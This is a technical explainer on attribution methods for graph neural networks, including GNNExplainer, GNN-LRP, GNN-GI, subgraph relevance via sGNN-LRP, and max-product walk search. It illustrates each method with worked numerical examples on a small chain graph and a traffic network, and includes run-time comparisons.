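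The same limit applies to transformers, the networks behind most language models, when researchers score the connections between a network's components to find the parts responsible for a behaviour. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) proves that any local interaction between two connections that enter the same input appears only in terms of second order or higher. Edge attribution patching uses only first-order terms, so it misses these interactions. A variant based on integrated gradients can include them, but it spreads them over individual connections without identifying which pairs interact. Integrated Hessians uses mixed derivatives to score pairs directly.

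### What a jointly optimised mask detects

An edge mask can respond to interactions if the method optimises all its values together, as GNNExplainer does. Suppose a search keeps the two of the four roads that preserve the most output. In model 1, it keeps either 12 and 23 or 52 and 24, and either pair gives an output of 1. Keeping 12 and 24 gives 0. In model 2, 12 and 24 are one of the two best pairs. The search therefore returns different edges for the two models, although their individual edge scores are identical.

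The mask doesn't show whether the edges in it depend on each other. In a third constructed model, ½(λ12 + λ52 + λ23 + λ24), every edge contributes separately. Any two edges give an output of 1, so the search could return 12 and 23 here too. For model 1, the mask also leaves out the other route, which contributes just as much.

The difference between models 1 and 2 disappears if the search can keep all four edges. He et al. prove that, in two-class prediction without a size penalty, GNNExplainer's objective is highest when the mask fully keeps every edge whose gradient is positive at every mask value. In both models, each edge's gradient is its partner's weight, so the mask keeps all four edges.

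In practice, joint optimisation may add less than expected. He and colleagues compared GNNExplainer with a much simpler rule that judges each edge separately and keeps those with a positive gradient. On a four-layer network that predicts a node's distance from the nearest infected node, the two methods' masks had an average cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 would mean they were identical apart from scale. The remaining differences could matter, and the researchers acknowledge that analysing edges individually may miss dependencies that arise in joint optimisation.

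Gui and colleagues tested whether a mask over whole walks would do better with the same training objective. On seven of nine datasets, removing the parts this mask ranked highest changed predictions more than removing those GNNExplainer ranked highest. But some of the improvement may not come from using walks, because the walk mask can also give an edge a different value in each layer, which GNNExplainer's mask can't.

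### When simpler scores are enough

In a network with one layer, each walk is a single edge, so edge scores identify every route. He and colleagues point out that if the layer is also linear, gradient times input, basic LRP, integrated gradients and deletion all give the same scores.

Simple scores may also be enough for deeper networks if the effects of their parts are nearly additive, so that the joint effect of several parts is close to the sum of their separate effects. Schnake and colleagues compared explanations on SchNet, a network that predicts properties of molecules. They started from an empty graph, added atoms in the order each explanation suggested, and averaged the output over the process. A higher average means that the explanation ranked the important atoms higher.

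| Scores used to order the atoms | Energy | Dipole moment |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.00 | 0.38 |
| Node scores | 10.39 | 0.87 |
| Edge scores (GNNExplainer) | 10.41 | 1.01 |
| Walk scores | 10.47 | 1.09 |

For energy, node scores achieved 97% of the improvement that walk scores achieved over adding atoms in a random order. For the dipole moment, which measures how unevenly charge is spread over the molecule, they achieved only 69%. Schnake and colleagues suggest that predicting the dipole moment may involve longer interactions. The test only evaluates which atoms are added, so the energy result means that walk scores were hardly needed to choose atoms for that property. Two explanations could still do equally well on this test but differ on the routes between those atoms.

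Some users only need to know which parts of the graph matter. Someone deciding where to put traffic cameras can use the four road scores without knowing where each car is going. A reader of a sentiment prediction may only want to know which words were enough to produce it. Gui and colleagues suggest that an edge-based method may have done better than theirs on their sentiment dataset because one or two keywords can be enough there.

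A user who doesn't know whether edge effects are additive can delete pairs of edges and compare each result with the sum of the two separate effects. In model 1, deleting edge 12 or edge 23 alone lowers the output by 1, but deleting both also lowers it by 1 rather than 2, so the edges interact. A molecule with 62 edges has 1,891 pairs, few enough to test them all on a small network. This test can miss some effects that involve three or more edges.

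## Splitting a prediction into walks

A score for each walk would distinguish the two traffic models. GNN-LRP, the method of Schnake and colleagues, calculates such a score for every walk through a trained network. In a simple network, the output is a sum with one term for each walk.

### The chain's 17 walks

In the three-node chain, a walk contributes the feature of its starting node multiplied by the weights of its two edges. Every edge weight is 1, so each walk's score equals the feature of its starting node.

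| Start | Walks | Score of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A→A→A, A→A→B, A→B→A, A→B→B, A→B→C | 1 | 5 |
| B | B→A→A, B→A→B, B→B→A, B→B→B, B→B→C, B→C→B, B→C→C | 0 | 0 |
| C | C→C→C, C→C→B, C→B→A, C→B→B, C→B→C | 2 | 10 |

The walk scores add up to the output of 15. Summing them by starting node gives 5, 0 and 10, the same node scores as LRP and gradient times input. Summing them by final node gives the CAM scores of 4, 6 and 5. Each set of node scores groups the walks by their position at one layer.

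Fifteen of the 17 walks visit B, and together they contribute 12 to the output. The other two, A→A→A and C→C→C, contribute a total of 3. Only these two remain after B is deleted, and their total matches the remaining output of 3.

This exact match depends on the chain being linear and unnormalised. If the network rescaled its edge weights as a real GCN does, the output would be 2.77, and walks through B would carry 2.02 of it. Deleting B would leave A and C with fewer connections, so rescaling the smaller graph would raise the weights of their self-connections from ½ to 1, and the output would rise to 3. ReLUs can also break the match. If a node computes ReLU(3 − 1) = 2, removing the source of the 3 lowers the result by 2 instead of 3, because ReLU turns the remaining −1 into 0.

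### Why each term has one edge weight per layer

A ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or returns 0. As long as a change in the edge weights doesn't switch any ReLU between these two states, the network only adds and multiplies, so its output is a polynomial in the edge weights.

Schnake and colleagues require the combine steps and the readout to be piecewise linear, meaning made up of linear pieces, and to scale with their inputs, as ReLU layers without biases do. Since Λ enters once in each of the T layers, multiplying every edge weight by s then gives

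f(sΛ) = s^T · f(Λ).

Halving every edge weight in the chain, for instance, lowers the output from 15 to 3.75. A polynomial scales this way only if every term contains exactly T edge weights.

A Taylor expansion can isolate these terms. It reconstructs a function's value from its value and derivatives at a reference point. Choosing that point is normally as difficult as choosing a baseline for integrated gradients. Schnake and colleagues use sΛ, the same graph with all its edge weights shrunk by a factor s, and let s approach 0. For the chain, the parts of the expansion are:

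| Reference point | Constant part, 15s² | First-order part, 30s(1 − s) | Second-order part, 15(1 − s)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.5 | 3.75 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| s = 0.1 | 0.15 | 2.7 | 12.15 |
| s → 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The three parts always add up to 15, but only the second-order part remains as s approaches 0. Similarly, only the order-T part remains in a network with T layers. Lower-order derivatives still contain edge weights, so they shrink to 0 along with s. Higher-order derivatives are 0 because no term has more than T edge weights.

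The expansion can't use s = 0 itself, since every ReLU would then receive an input of 0, where its slope changes abruptly. For any positive s, the ReLUs are in the same states as for the actual graph.

The result is a relevance score for each bag B of T edges:

R_B = (1/α!) · ∂^T f/(∂λ₁ … ∂λ_T) · λ₁ · … · λ_T,

where λ₁ to λ_T are the weights of the edges in the bag. The factor α! corrects for repetition. It is the product of the factorials of the number of times each edge occurs. With weight w on the edge A–B, the chain's output is w² + 5w + 9, and its second derivative with respect to w is 2. The bag that contains A–B twice has α! = 2, so its relevance is 1. In a network with one layer, the formula is simply gradient times input.

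### From bags of edges to walks

This formula needs derivatives of order T, which are hard to compute for a large network. Schnake and colleagues avoid them by treating the edge weights in each layer as separate variables. If A–B has weight w₁ in layer 1 and w₂ in layer 2, the chain's output becomes

w₁w₂ + 2w₁ + 3w₂ + 9.

The square has disappeared because the output is linear in each layer's weights. Each remaining product takes one edge from each layer. A message that arrives at B in layer 1 can only leave from B in layer 2, so the edges in each product connect to form a walk.

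The correction for repeated edges is also no longer needed. The second derivative with respect to w was 2 because it counted the product w₁w₂ twice, once for each order of differentiation. With separate variables, the derivative with respect to w₁ and w₂ is 1.

The bag with one use each of A–B and B–C has a relevance of 3. The walks divide this into 1 for information from A that reaches C and 2 for information from C that reaches A. Recording each edge's direction would separate these two cases, but not all cases. In a three-layer network, A→A→B→A and A→B→A→A use the same directed edges. Only the order of the edges shows whether A's information goes to B and back in the last two layers or in the first two.

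### GNN-GI: one gradient step per layer

Splitting the output into walks also simplifies the calculation, because a walk's score follows from a series of ordinary first derivatives. Let K, L and M be the last three nodes of a walk. The calculation starts at the output and scores the final edge:

R_LM = ∂f/∂λ_LM · λ_LM.

This score depends on the state of node L, and therefore on the edge weights one layer down. The next step treats the score as if it were the output and attributes it to the edge from K to L:

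R_KLM = ∂R_LM/∂λ_KL · λ_KL.

The process continues until it reaches the first layer. Schnake and colleagues call this method GNN-GI, where GI stands for gradient times input, and prove that adding its walk scores gives the correct score for each bag.

For walks in the chain that end with the edge from B to C, the first step gives R_BC = 3, since B's state after layer 1 is 3. As a function of the edge weights in layer 1, that 3 is

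1·λ_AB + 0·λ_BB + 2·λ_CB.

The second step therefore gives 1 to A→B→C, 0 to B→B→C and 2 to C→B→C.

DIG, a software library for graph networks, implements GNN-GI as a recursive function. The function takes the gradient of the current score with respect to one layer's edge weights and multiplies each gradient by the corresponding weight. It then repeats this one layer down for every edge that leads into the current one. The chain needs eight gradient calculations, one for the output and one for each of the seven directed edges in layer 2.

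One of GNN-GI's two weaknesses is that its scores may not add up to the output if the network has bias terms. Suppose layer 1 adds a bias of 1 to every node in the chain. The states after that layer become 2, 4 and 3, and the output rises to 22. The walk scores still add up to 15, because the other 7 comes from terms that contain only a layer-2 edge weight and the bias.

The other weakness is that gradients in deep networks are noisy. They can change sharply between nearly identical inputs, a problem known as gradient shattering.

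### GNN-LRP: one relevance step per layer

GNN-LRP keeps the nested structure of GNN-GI but replaces each gradient step with an LRP step. *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks* (Esders, Schnake and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a small change to ordinary LRP. LRP adds up the relevance that a neuron receives from different nodes, whereas GNN-LRP keeps a separate record for each node the relevance has passed through, so that by the first layer each record describes a complete walk.

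For a GCN, the rule that Schnake and colleagues give for one step is

R_{jKL…} = Σ_{k∈K} [λ_JK h_j ŵ_jk / Σ_{J′} Σ_{j′∈J′} λ_{J′K} h_{j′} ŵ_{j′k}] · R_{kL…}.

The symbols have these meanings:

- J and K are the walk's nodes in the lower and upper layer. L and the dots stand for the nodes closer to the output.
- j is a neuron of node J, and k is a neuron of node K.
- λ_JK is the weight of the edge from J to K.
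- h_j is the activation of neuron j, meaning the number it passes on.
- ŵ_jk = w_jk + γ · max(0, w_jk), where w_jk is the learned weight from neuron j to neuron k. The user chooses γ, which is 0 or larger.
- R_{kL…} is the relevance that neuron k has received along this walk so far.

The numerator is neuron j's contribution to neuron k, adjusted by γ. The denominator is the sum of the adjusted contributions from every neuron of every node with an edge to K, including K itself if it has a self-connection. Neuron j receives a share of k's relevance proportional to its adjusted contribution. The shares add up to 1, so no relevance disappears. At the end, the walk's score is the sum of the relevance over the neurons of its starting node.

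In the chain, C's final state gives it a relevance of 5. B supplied 3 of that 5, so the partial walk B→C gets 3. A supplied 1 of B's 3, so A→B→C gets 1, which equals its GNN-GI score. Changing γ doesn't change these scores because all the weights are equal and positive.

Tracking relevance for each neuron matters when a node carries several signals. In model 1 of the traffic example, one feature of v2 holds the signal from v1 and another holds the signal from v5. Only the first affects v3, so all of v3's relevance goes to that feature and then to v1. The walk v1→v2→v3 gets 1, and v5→v2→v3 gets 0. If the method merged v2's features after the first step and split the total in proportion to how much v1 and v5 sent, each walk would get ½, and the routes would again be indistinguishable.

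### What γ does

Consider a neuron with a relevance of 2 that receives contributions of 3 and −1. With γ = 0, each input gets its own contribution, 3 or −1. With γ = 1, the rule doubles the positive contribution to 6 and leaves the negative one at −1. The adjusted total is 5, so the inputs get

2 · 6/5 = 2.4 and 2 · (−1)/5 = −0.4.

As γ becomes very large, the scores approach 2 and 0. Both sets of scores add up to 2, but a larger γ gives less relevance to evidence against the prediction.

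The effect is greatest when large contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 100 and −98 also sum to 2. With γ = 0, the inputs get scores of 100 and −98, which can dwarf everything else in the explanation. With γ = 1, they get about 3.9 and −1.9.

Setting γ = 0 turns GNN-LRP into GNN-GI. Schnake and colleagues compared the two on a graph isomorphism network (GIN), a graph network whose combine step is a small multilayer network. They trained it to distinguish two classes of 20-node graphs. In one class, each new node attaches to one existing node and is more likely to attach to a node that already has many connections. In the other, new nodes are more likely to attach to nodes with few connections, and every fifth new node attaches to two nodes.

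For a graph of the first class, GNN-LRP used γ = 2 in the first layer and γ = 1 in the second. It assigned most of the relevance to walks that passed through the best-connected node or stayed there. Schnake and colleagues thought GNN-GI gave several regions of the same graph too much positive or negative relevance. They found that its noise was worse on VGG-16, a much deeper image network that they treated as a graph network on a grid of pixels.

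A positive γ reduces this noise but departs from the inputs' actual contributions, and the theory doesn't determine how large γ should be. Schnake and colleagues used γ = 3 for a network that classifies the sentiment of sentences. For VGG-16, they started at 0.5 in the third block of layers, halved the value in each later block, and used 0 in the final classifier.

### The deep Taylor justification

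When γ is above 0, the walk scores are no longer terms of the Taylor expansion the method started from. Schnake and colleagues acknowledge that GNN-LRP has no single analytical formula, and they justify it with deep Taylor decomposition. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes this as a series of first-order Taylor expansions from the top layer down to the input. It expands each neuron's relevance in terms of the neurons below, rather than expanding the whole network at once.

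The argument for a GCN has three steps:

1. Assume that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a factor that barely changes with the activations below, R_k = h_k · c_k.
2. Treat c_k as constant and use LRP to divide h_k · c_k among the neuron's incoming connections.
3. Show that the relevance of each neuron below again has the form h_j · c_j, with c_j roughly constant. The same argument then applies one layer further down.

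For the GCN rule, the new factor is

c_j = Σ_{k∈K} λ_JK ŵ_jk · (h_k/p_k) · c_k,

where p_k is the denominator of the rule. When γ = 0, p_k equals h_k for every active neuron, so the ratio is 1 and c_j doesn't change until a ReLU switches. When γ is positive, the ratio depends on the activations, but only through sums over many neurons. Schnake and colleagues consider this dependence weak enough to ignore.

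The third step excludes some rules that look reasonable. For example, if a rule first adds up the contributions from each neighbouring node and then applies γ to these totals instead of to the individual neurons, the resulting relevance no longer has the form h_j · c_j, so the argument can't continue to the next layer.

*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) casts doubt on this kind of justification. Each expansion needs a reference point, called a root. If the roots stay the same when the input changes slightly, the method reduces to gradient times input. If the roots may depend on the input, the theory can justify any explanation. The study also found that in practice the roots were not in the same linear region as the input, although the theory assumes they are. It examined heat maps in general, not GNN-LRP, but the argument for GNN-LRP relies on the same theory. Showing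 that a propagation rule is consistent with deep Taylor decomposition can't establish that it is better than another rule.

### Computing the score of one walk

GNN-LRP can use standard gradient software instead of its own code for passing relevance backward. Schnake and colleagues change the forward pass so that its output stays the same but multiplying each input by its gradient gives relevance. For the neuron with contributions 3 and −1, the program computes the adjusted sum, 6 − 1 = 5 for γ = 1. It then multiplies this sum by the ratio ⅖, which the gradient software treats as a constant. The neuron still outputs 2, but multiplying each input by its gradient now gives 6 · ⅖ = 2.4 and −1 · ⅖ = −0.4.

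To follow one walk, in each layer the program also treats the states of all nodes except the one on the walk as constants, so the gradient flows back only along that walk. Multiplying the gradient at the starting node by that node's features gives the walk's score. Lifting the restriction to one node in a single layer gives the total score of all walks that are the same in every other layer, so a user can ignore layers that don't matter for a question.

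This procedure takes a forward and a backward pass for each walk. The computation needed to find the most relevant walks this way grows exponentially with the network's depth, as Xiong and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper on walk search.

### Biases, norms and smooth activations

GNN-LRP handles biases differently from GNN-GI. The GCN rule has no bias in its denominator, so it divides all of a neuron's relevance among the neuron's inputs. In the chain with a bias of 1 in layer 1, the walk scores therefore include the bias's contribution and add up to the full output of 22. As a result, A→A→A gets a score of 2 instead of 1, although A's feature and the edge weights haven't changed.

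Negative biases cause less trouble than positive ones. If a neuron receives 3 and 1 and has a bias of −2, its output is 2. Gradient times input gives the inputs 3 and 1, which add up to twice the output. LRP gives them 1.5 and 0.5, which spreads the reduction over both. A positive bias can activate a neuron that receives no input, so LRP has nothing to divide the relevance among. Schnake and colleagues therefore restricted the biases of their networks for the 20-node graphs to zero or below. Someone who wants to explain an existing network can't impose this restriction.

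The readout can also violate the assumptions. To predict a molecule's dipole moment, SchNet computes a vector μ and returns its length, ‖μ‖. Doubling μ doubles its length, so the length scales correctly, but it isn't piecewise linear. Schnake and colleagues replace it with the dot product of μ and a fixed vector of length 1 that points in the predicted direction. If μ is (3, 4), its length is 5, and its dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is also 5. This output is linear in μ, so GNN-LRP applies. The walks then explain how far the vector extends in its predicted direction, but not why it points that way.

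Many newer networks for molecules don't use ReLU. Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues (2025), in *Peering inside the black box by learning the relevance of many-body functions*, applied GNN-LRP to networks that use SiLU, a smooth alternative. They note that the decomposition is exact for ReLU but only a first-order approximation for SiLU. The relevance scores therefore don't add up to the predicted energy, so they report relevance in arbitrary units instead of units of energy. The scores can still show which interactions matter more than others, but a walk's score is no longer the amount it contributes to the output.

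### Rules for other architectures

The GCN rule doesn't carry over unchanged to other networks because, as Xiong and colleagues note in their 2022 paper on subgraph attribution, the propagation rule depends on the network's structure. Schnake and colleagues give two rules besides the one for the GCN. For a GIN, the method first uses ordinary LRP to pass relevance through the small network in the combine step, then divides it among the neighbouring nodes in proportion to λ_JK · h_j.

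The other rule is for spectral networks, which use several matrices in each layer. The spectral network in the experiments used the identity matrix, the adjacency matrix with self-connections, and the square of that matrix, with the last two scaled down. The rule combines the contributions through all three before dividing the relevance. Since the squared matrix links nodes two edges apart, one step of a walk can skip over a node, and the score doesn't show which node was skipped.

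γ has to be 0 on SchNet, because the γ rule needs a linear layer between two ReLUs and SchNet doesn't have this structure. GNN-LRP is therefore identical to GNN-GI on SchNet, so the walk scores in the earlier comparison of molecular explanations lacked the protection against noise that motivated GNN-LRP.

Work in 2025 extended the method to networks whose features include directions in space. Esders and colleagues applied GNN-LRP to SchNet and to PaiNN, a network for molecules in which each atom has vectors as well as ordinary numbers as features. When the molecule rotates, the vectors rotate with it. Bonneau and colleagues used PaiNN and SO3Net, whose features can represent more complex spatial patterns. In both of these networks, an edge has a separate weight for each feature, and the weight depends on the relative positions of the two nodes. The rule therefore has two parts:

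- In the aggregation step, each feature's relevance is divided among the neighbouring nodes, using that feature's own edge weights.
- In the update step, which mixes the features within a node, relevance is divided among the features with a generalised version of the γ rule.

The original γ rule increases positive weights, which increases positive contributions only if the activations aren't negative. ReLU guarantees this, but SiLU can return negative values. A negative activation times a positive weight is a negative contribution, and the original rule would make it more negative.

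Attention raises a different problem, because the weight on a connection depends on the features. Suppose a message is p · x, where x is a feature and the attention weight p equals x. If x = 3, the message is 9. Its gradient with respect to x is 6, so gradient times input gives 18, twice the message. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) treats the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. The gradient is then 3 and the score is 9. The paper also treats the rescaling factor in layer normalisation, another standard part of transformers, as a constant.

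*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses a modified backward pass of this kind to trace failures of large language models. It builds a graph whose edges show how much relevance passes from each hidden state in one layer to each hidden state in a lower one. If there are other layers in between, an edge sums the relevance over all routes through them. A GNN-LRP walk instead specifies the node visited in every layer.

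Schnake and colleagues don't list graph attention networks among the architectures GNN-LRP covers, but they note that the method can in principle use different edges in each layer. Holding the attention weights constant would give each layer of a graph attention network its own matrix of edge weights, which the GCN rule could then use. The walk scores would show how information moved given those weights, but not how the features influenced the weights. If a feature matters mainly because it directs attention to another node, its walks could have scores near 0.

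## Computing walk relevance without listing every walk

GNN-LRP needs a forward and a backward pass for every walk it scores, and large graphs and deep networks have too many walks to score them all this way. Users usually want only the total relevance of the walks inside some part of the graph or a short list of the most relevant walks. Xiong and colleagues' 2022 paper on subgraph attribution shows how to compute the total exactly, and their 2023 paper on walk search shows how to find the most relevant walks.

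### How fast the number of walks grows

At each step, a walk can go to any node connected to the current one, including the current node. If every node has d connections, counting its self-connection, a T-layer network on a graph with M nodes has M·d^T walks. In the three-node chain, each additional layer multiplies the number of walks by about 2.4.

Many of the published run times are for BA-2motif, a synthetic dataset whose graphs have 25 nodes and about as many edges. Counting self-connections, each node has about three connections on average. A three-layer network therefore has at least 700 walks on such a graph, and a seven-layer network at least 60,000. The true numbers are higher because some nodes have many more connections than others. In a two-layer network, a node with 100 connections is the middle step of 10,000 walks, compared with 9 for a node with three connections.

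The worst case is a graph in which every node connects to every other. Any sequence of T+1 nodes is then a walk, so a graph with M nodes has M^(T+1) walks.

### The relevance of a walk is a product

The GNN-LRP rule divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons below it. Let q_jk be the share of neuron k's relevance that goes to neuron j, and let r_k be the relevance that neuron k has after the last layer. For a neuron-level walk, which specifies one neuron in each layer from j₀ at the input to j_T at the output, the relevance is

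R = q_{j₀j₁} · q_{j₁j₂} · … · q_{j_{T−1}j_T} · r_{j_T}.

Each node in the chain has only one neuron, so the neuron-level and node-level walks are the same. For the walk A→B→C, the relevance starts as C's final state of 5. B supplied ⅗ of that, and A supplied ⅓ of B's state after layer 1. The walk's relevance is therefore ⅓ · ⅗ · 5 = 1, which matches its score in the full list of walks.

Xiong and colleagues note that this formula has the same form as the probability of a path in a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current position. They imagine a particle that starts at the output and moves down one layer at a time. In the three-node chain, it starts at C with probability 5/15, moves to B with probability ⅗ and then to A with probability ⅓. The path's probability is 1/15, and multiplying it by the output of 15 gives the walk's relevance.

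The comparison is useful because efficient Markov chain algorithms exist for adding up the probabilities of many paths without listing them, and for finding the most probable path. Unlike probabilities, shares of relevance can be negative. This affects the algorithms that search for a maximum but not those that add.

### Adding up the walks inside a set

Schnake and colleagues define the relevance of a subgraph as the sum of the relevance of all walks that stay inside a chosen set of nodes S. This sum corresponds to the probability that the particle never leaves S. Computing it directly means scoring up to |S|^(T+1) walks, where |S| is the number of nodes in the set.

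Most of that work is repetition. Walks that differ only in their last step have all their other factors in common, so a program can add the differing parts first and multiply once, just as ab + ac = a(b + c). Applying this at every layer gives the rule that Xiong and colleagues call subgraph GNN-LRP, or sGNN-LRP:

r_j = Σ_{K∈S} Σ_{k∈K} q_jk · r_k.

Here j is a neuron of a node in S, and the sums cover every neuron k of every node K in S one layer up. The rule is ordinary LRP except that it discards all relevance that reaches a node outside S. Summing the relevance that remains at the input gives the subgraph's relevance.

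For the set {A, B} in the chain, the computation is:

| | A | B | Discarded at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final states | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| After passing through layer 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 2 |
| After passing through layer 1 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 0 | 4 |

The result is 4, which equals the total relevance of the walks within the set. A→A→A, A→A→B, A→B→A and A→B→B each have a relevance of 1, and the four that start at B each have 0. The discarded relevance, 5 + 2 + 4 = 11, is the rest of the output.

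Each layer has at most |S|² connections between nodes in the set, so the cost is O(T|S|²) if the number of neurons per node is fixed. This cost grows linearly with depth instead of exponentially. Xiong and colleagues prove that the result exactly equals the sum over the individual walks.

Ordinary LRP and GNN-LRP, which researchers had developed separately, are both special cases of this formula. If S contains every node, the rule discards nothing and is ordinary LRP. If S contains one node at each layer, which can differ between layers, the rule follows a single walk and is GNN-LRP.

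Standard gradient software can also compute sGNN-LRP. The program modifies the forward pass in the same way as for a single walk, but treats only the states of nodes outside S as constants. One forward and one backward pass then give the relevance of the whole set.

### Run times for subgraph relevance

Xiong and colleagues timed both approaches for sets of five nodes, averaging over 50 graphs from each dataset. MUTAG and Mutagenicity contain molecules, and Graph-SST2 contains sentences as parse trees.

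| Dataset | Network | Scoring each walk (ms) | sGNN-LRP (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motif | 3-layer GIN | 224 | 4.22 |
| BA-2motif | 5-layer GIN | 6,070 | 6.44 |
| BA-2motif | 7-layer GIN | 142,000 | 9.81 |
| MUTAG | 3-layer GIN | 4,230 | 28.90 |
| Mutagenicity | 3-layer GIN | 4,280 | 26.68 |
| Graph-SST2 | 3-layer GCN | 316,000 | 29.94 |

Xiong and colleagues found that, on a seven-layer network, sGNN-LRP took less than a hundredth of a second, while scoring every walk individually took more than two minutes. sGNN-LRP was also much faster than GNNExplainer and about as fast as simple gradient heat maps.

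The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage, because the slower program seems to have scored every possible sequence of the five nodes, with repeats, whether or not edges connected them. Its running time grew about 25-fold with every two added layers, as does the number of such sequences. For seven layers there are 5⁸ = 390,625 sequences, but if the five nodes form a ring, only 10,935 of them are actual walks. A program that followed the edges would need about 4 seconds at the same time per walk, still about 400 times as long as sGNN-LRP.

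sGNN-LRP doesn't choose the set. A graph with 25 nodes has more than 33 million subsets, too many to try even at a few milliseconds each. Xiong and colleagues instead build up sets greedily, adding whichever node gives the best score at each stage. Ordering all 25 nodes this way takes 25 + 24 + … + 1 = 325 scores. As with any greedy search, the result may not be the best possible set.

### Counting walks that leave the set

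Subgraph relevance excludes any walk that leaves the subgraph, even for one step. Xiong and colleagues argue that this captures only half of what makes a subgraph important. The network should make nearly the same prediction from an important subgraph alone, and its prediction should change sharply when that subgraph is removed. The second condition depends on every walk that passes through the subgraph, including walks that start or end outside it.

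Their generalised score includes these walks at a discount. It multiplies a walk's relevance by α, a number between 0 and 1, once for each position at which the walk is outside the set. Walks that never visit the set don't count at all. For {A, B}, the walks contribute as follows:

| Positions outside the set | Walks with nonzero relevance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A→A→A, A→A→B, A→B→A, A→B→B | 4 |
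| 1 | A→B→C, C→B→A, C→B→B | 5α |
| 2 | C→C→B, C→B→C | 4α² |
| 3 | C→C→C | not counted |

The total is 4 + 5α + 4α², or 7.5 at α = 0.5. At α = 0 it is the original score of 4, which is also what the chain would output if only A and B were left. At α = 1 it is 13, which is how much the output would fall if A and B were deleted. The totals match these outputs exactly because the chain is linear and unnormalised, but they still show what relevance measures at α = 0 and α = 1.

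The computation again works backward through the layers, but it multiplies relevance at outside nodes by α instead of discarding it. With α = 0.5, this gives 7.75 for {A, B}. That total includes 2 · 0.5³ = 0.25 from C→C→C, a walk entirely outside the set. A second pass computes the relevance of the nodes outside the set so that the program can subtract this 0.25, leaving 7.5. Because the first pass covers the whole graph, the amount of computation no longer depends only on the size of the set.

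The method has no rule for choosing α. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, the best value varied with the dataset and the task, and they left a tuning procedure to future work. The formula in an appendix to their paper discounts nodes inside the set instead of outside it, which contradicts the theorem in the main text.

### Searching for the most relevant walk

Someone who doesn't yet know which part of the graph to examine may want to start with the most relevant walks. Xiong and colleagues (2023) find them with a max-product algorithm, which has the same structure as sGNN-LRP but takes maxima instead of sums.

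Five walks in the chain tie for the highest score, so suppose that the edge from B to C has weight 2 in that direction. C's final state rises from 5 to 8, the output rises to 18, and C→B→C becomes the single most relevant walk, with a score of 4. The algorithm finds it in two steps:

1. For each node after layer 1, it finds the best final step. From B, ending at A or B gives 3 and ending at C gives 6, so it records C and the value 6. The best value is 1 from A and 2 from C.
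2. For each node at the input, it finds the best first step. C supplied ⅔ of B's state, so going from C to B gives ⅔ · 6 = 4, while staying at C gives 2. The best value is 2 from A and 0 from B.

The highest value at the input is 4, at C. Following the recorded steps from there gives C→B→C.

This works because the best way to continue from B is the same however the walk reached B. The algorithm therefore needs to store only one continuation for each node copy and makes one comparison per layer edge. With four layers, the chain has 28 layer edges but 99 walks.

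### Exact search for neuron-level walks

The algorithm can fail if some factors are negative. Suppose the possible continuations from a neuron have values of 3 and −5, and the factor for the step leading to that neuron is −1. The algorithm would keep 3 and end up with −3, although keeping −5 would have given 5.

Xiong and colleagues solve this by searching for the walk with the largest absolute relevance. The absolute value of a product is the product of the absolute values, so every factor in the search is positive or zero. However, the walk found this way may count against the prediction, so someone looking for evidence in favour has to continue down the ranking until they find enough walks with positive relevance.

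Getting the second-best walk doesn't require a new search. In the chain with the heavier edge, every walk other than C→B→C belongs to one of three groups:

- Walks that don't start at C. The best is A→B→C, with a relevance of 2.
- Walks that start at C but don't go to B next. The best are C→C→B and C→C→C, with 2.
- Walks that start with C→B but don't end at C. The best are C→B→A and C→B→B, with 2.

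The best walk across all the groups is the second-best overall, and in this example five walks tie for that place. To continue the ranking, the algorithm takes the group that contained the walk it just found and splits it in the same way. The values recorded during the first search give the best continuation from each neuron, so finding each new walk takes little computation.

Xiong and colleagues call the complete method EMP-neu, short for exact max-product search for neuron-level walks. If each node has at most N neurons and the method ranks K̃ walks, its cost is

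O(T·M²·N² + K̃·T²·M·N).

The first term covers the initial search, and the second covers the rest of the ranking. On BA-2motif, EMP-neu found the top 100 walks in 3.4 seconds, while an exhaustive search took over three hours. The ranking matched the exhaustive search on both graphs that Xiong and colleagues checked.

These two rankings also show that a list of top neuron-level walks can be uninformative. In the first graph, the top 54 walks had the same relevance to seven decimal places. They all went through the same sequence of neurons and differed only in which nodes those neurons belonged to. In the second graph, the first 64 walks all had negative relevance, so finding one positive walk would have meant ranking 65. On ten MUTAG graphs, by contrast, more than half of the top walks were positive when γ, the setting that favours positive contributions, was at least 0.2.

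### Approximate search for node-level walks

Most users want node-level walks, and the most relevant of these may not contain the most relevant neuron-level walk. The relevance of a node-level walk is the sum of the relevances of all the neuron-level walks inside it. The max-product algorithm doesn't work for this sum because the best continuation from a node can depend on which of its neurons carry the relevance, and therefore on the earlier nodes in the walk.

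For example, suppose node v2 has two neurons. Its first neuron receives a relevance of 3 from v3, and its second receives 2 from v4. Below v2, the first neuron divides its relevance equally between v1 and v6, while the second passes everything to v5. The walks have these scores:

| Walk | Relevance |
|---|---|
| v1→v2→v3 | 1.5 |
| v6→v2→v3 | 1.5 |
| v5→v2→v4 | 2 |

A search that keeps only one continuation for v2 misses the best walk, because it selects v3, which sends 3, over v4, which sends 2.

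Xiong and colleagues accept this risk in AMP-ave, short for approximate max-product search by averaging. It works in four steps:

1. Start with the relevance of every neuron after the last layer.
2. For each node one layer down, compute the relevance its neurons would receive from each node above, and add this up over the neurons.
3. Record the node above that gives the largest total. Keep the separate values for each neuron, since the next layer needs them.
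4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 down to the input, choose the starting node with the highest total, and follow the recorded choices.

AMP-ave keeps the values for each neuron, so it computes the chosen walk's relevance correctly. Its only possible error is missing a walk with a higher score. To rank more than one walk, AMP-ave splits the remaining walks into groups as EMP-neu does.

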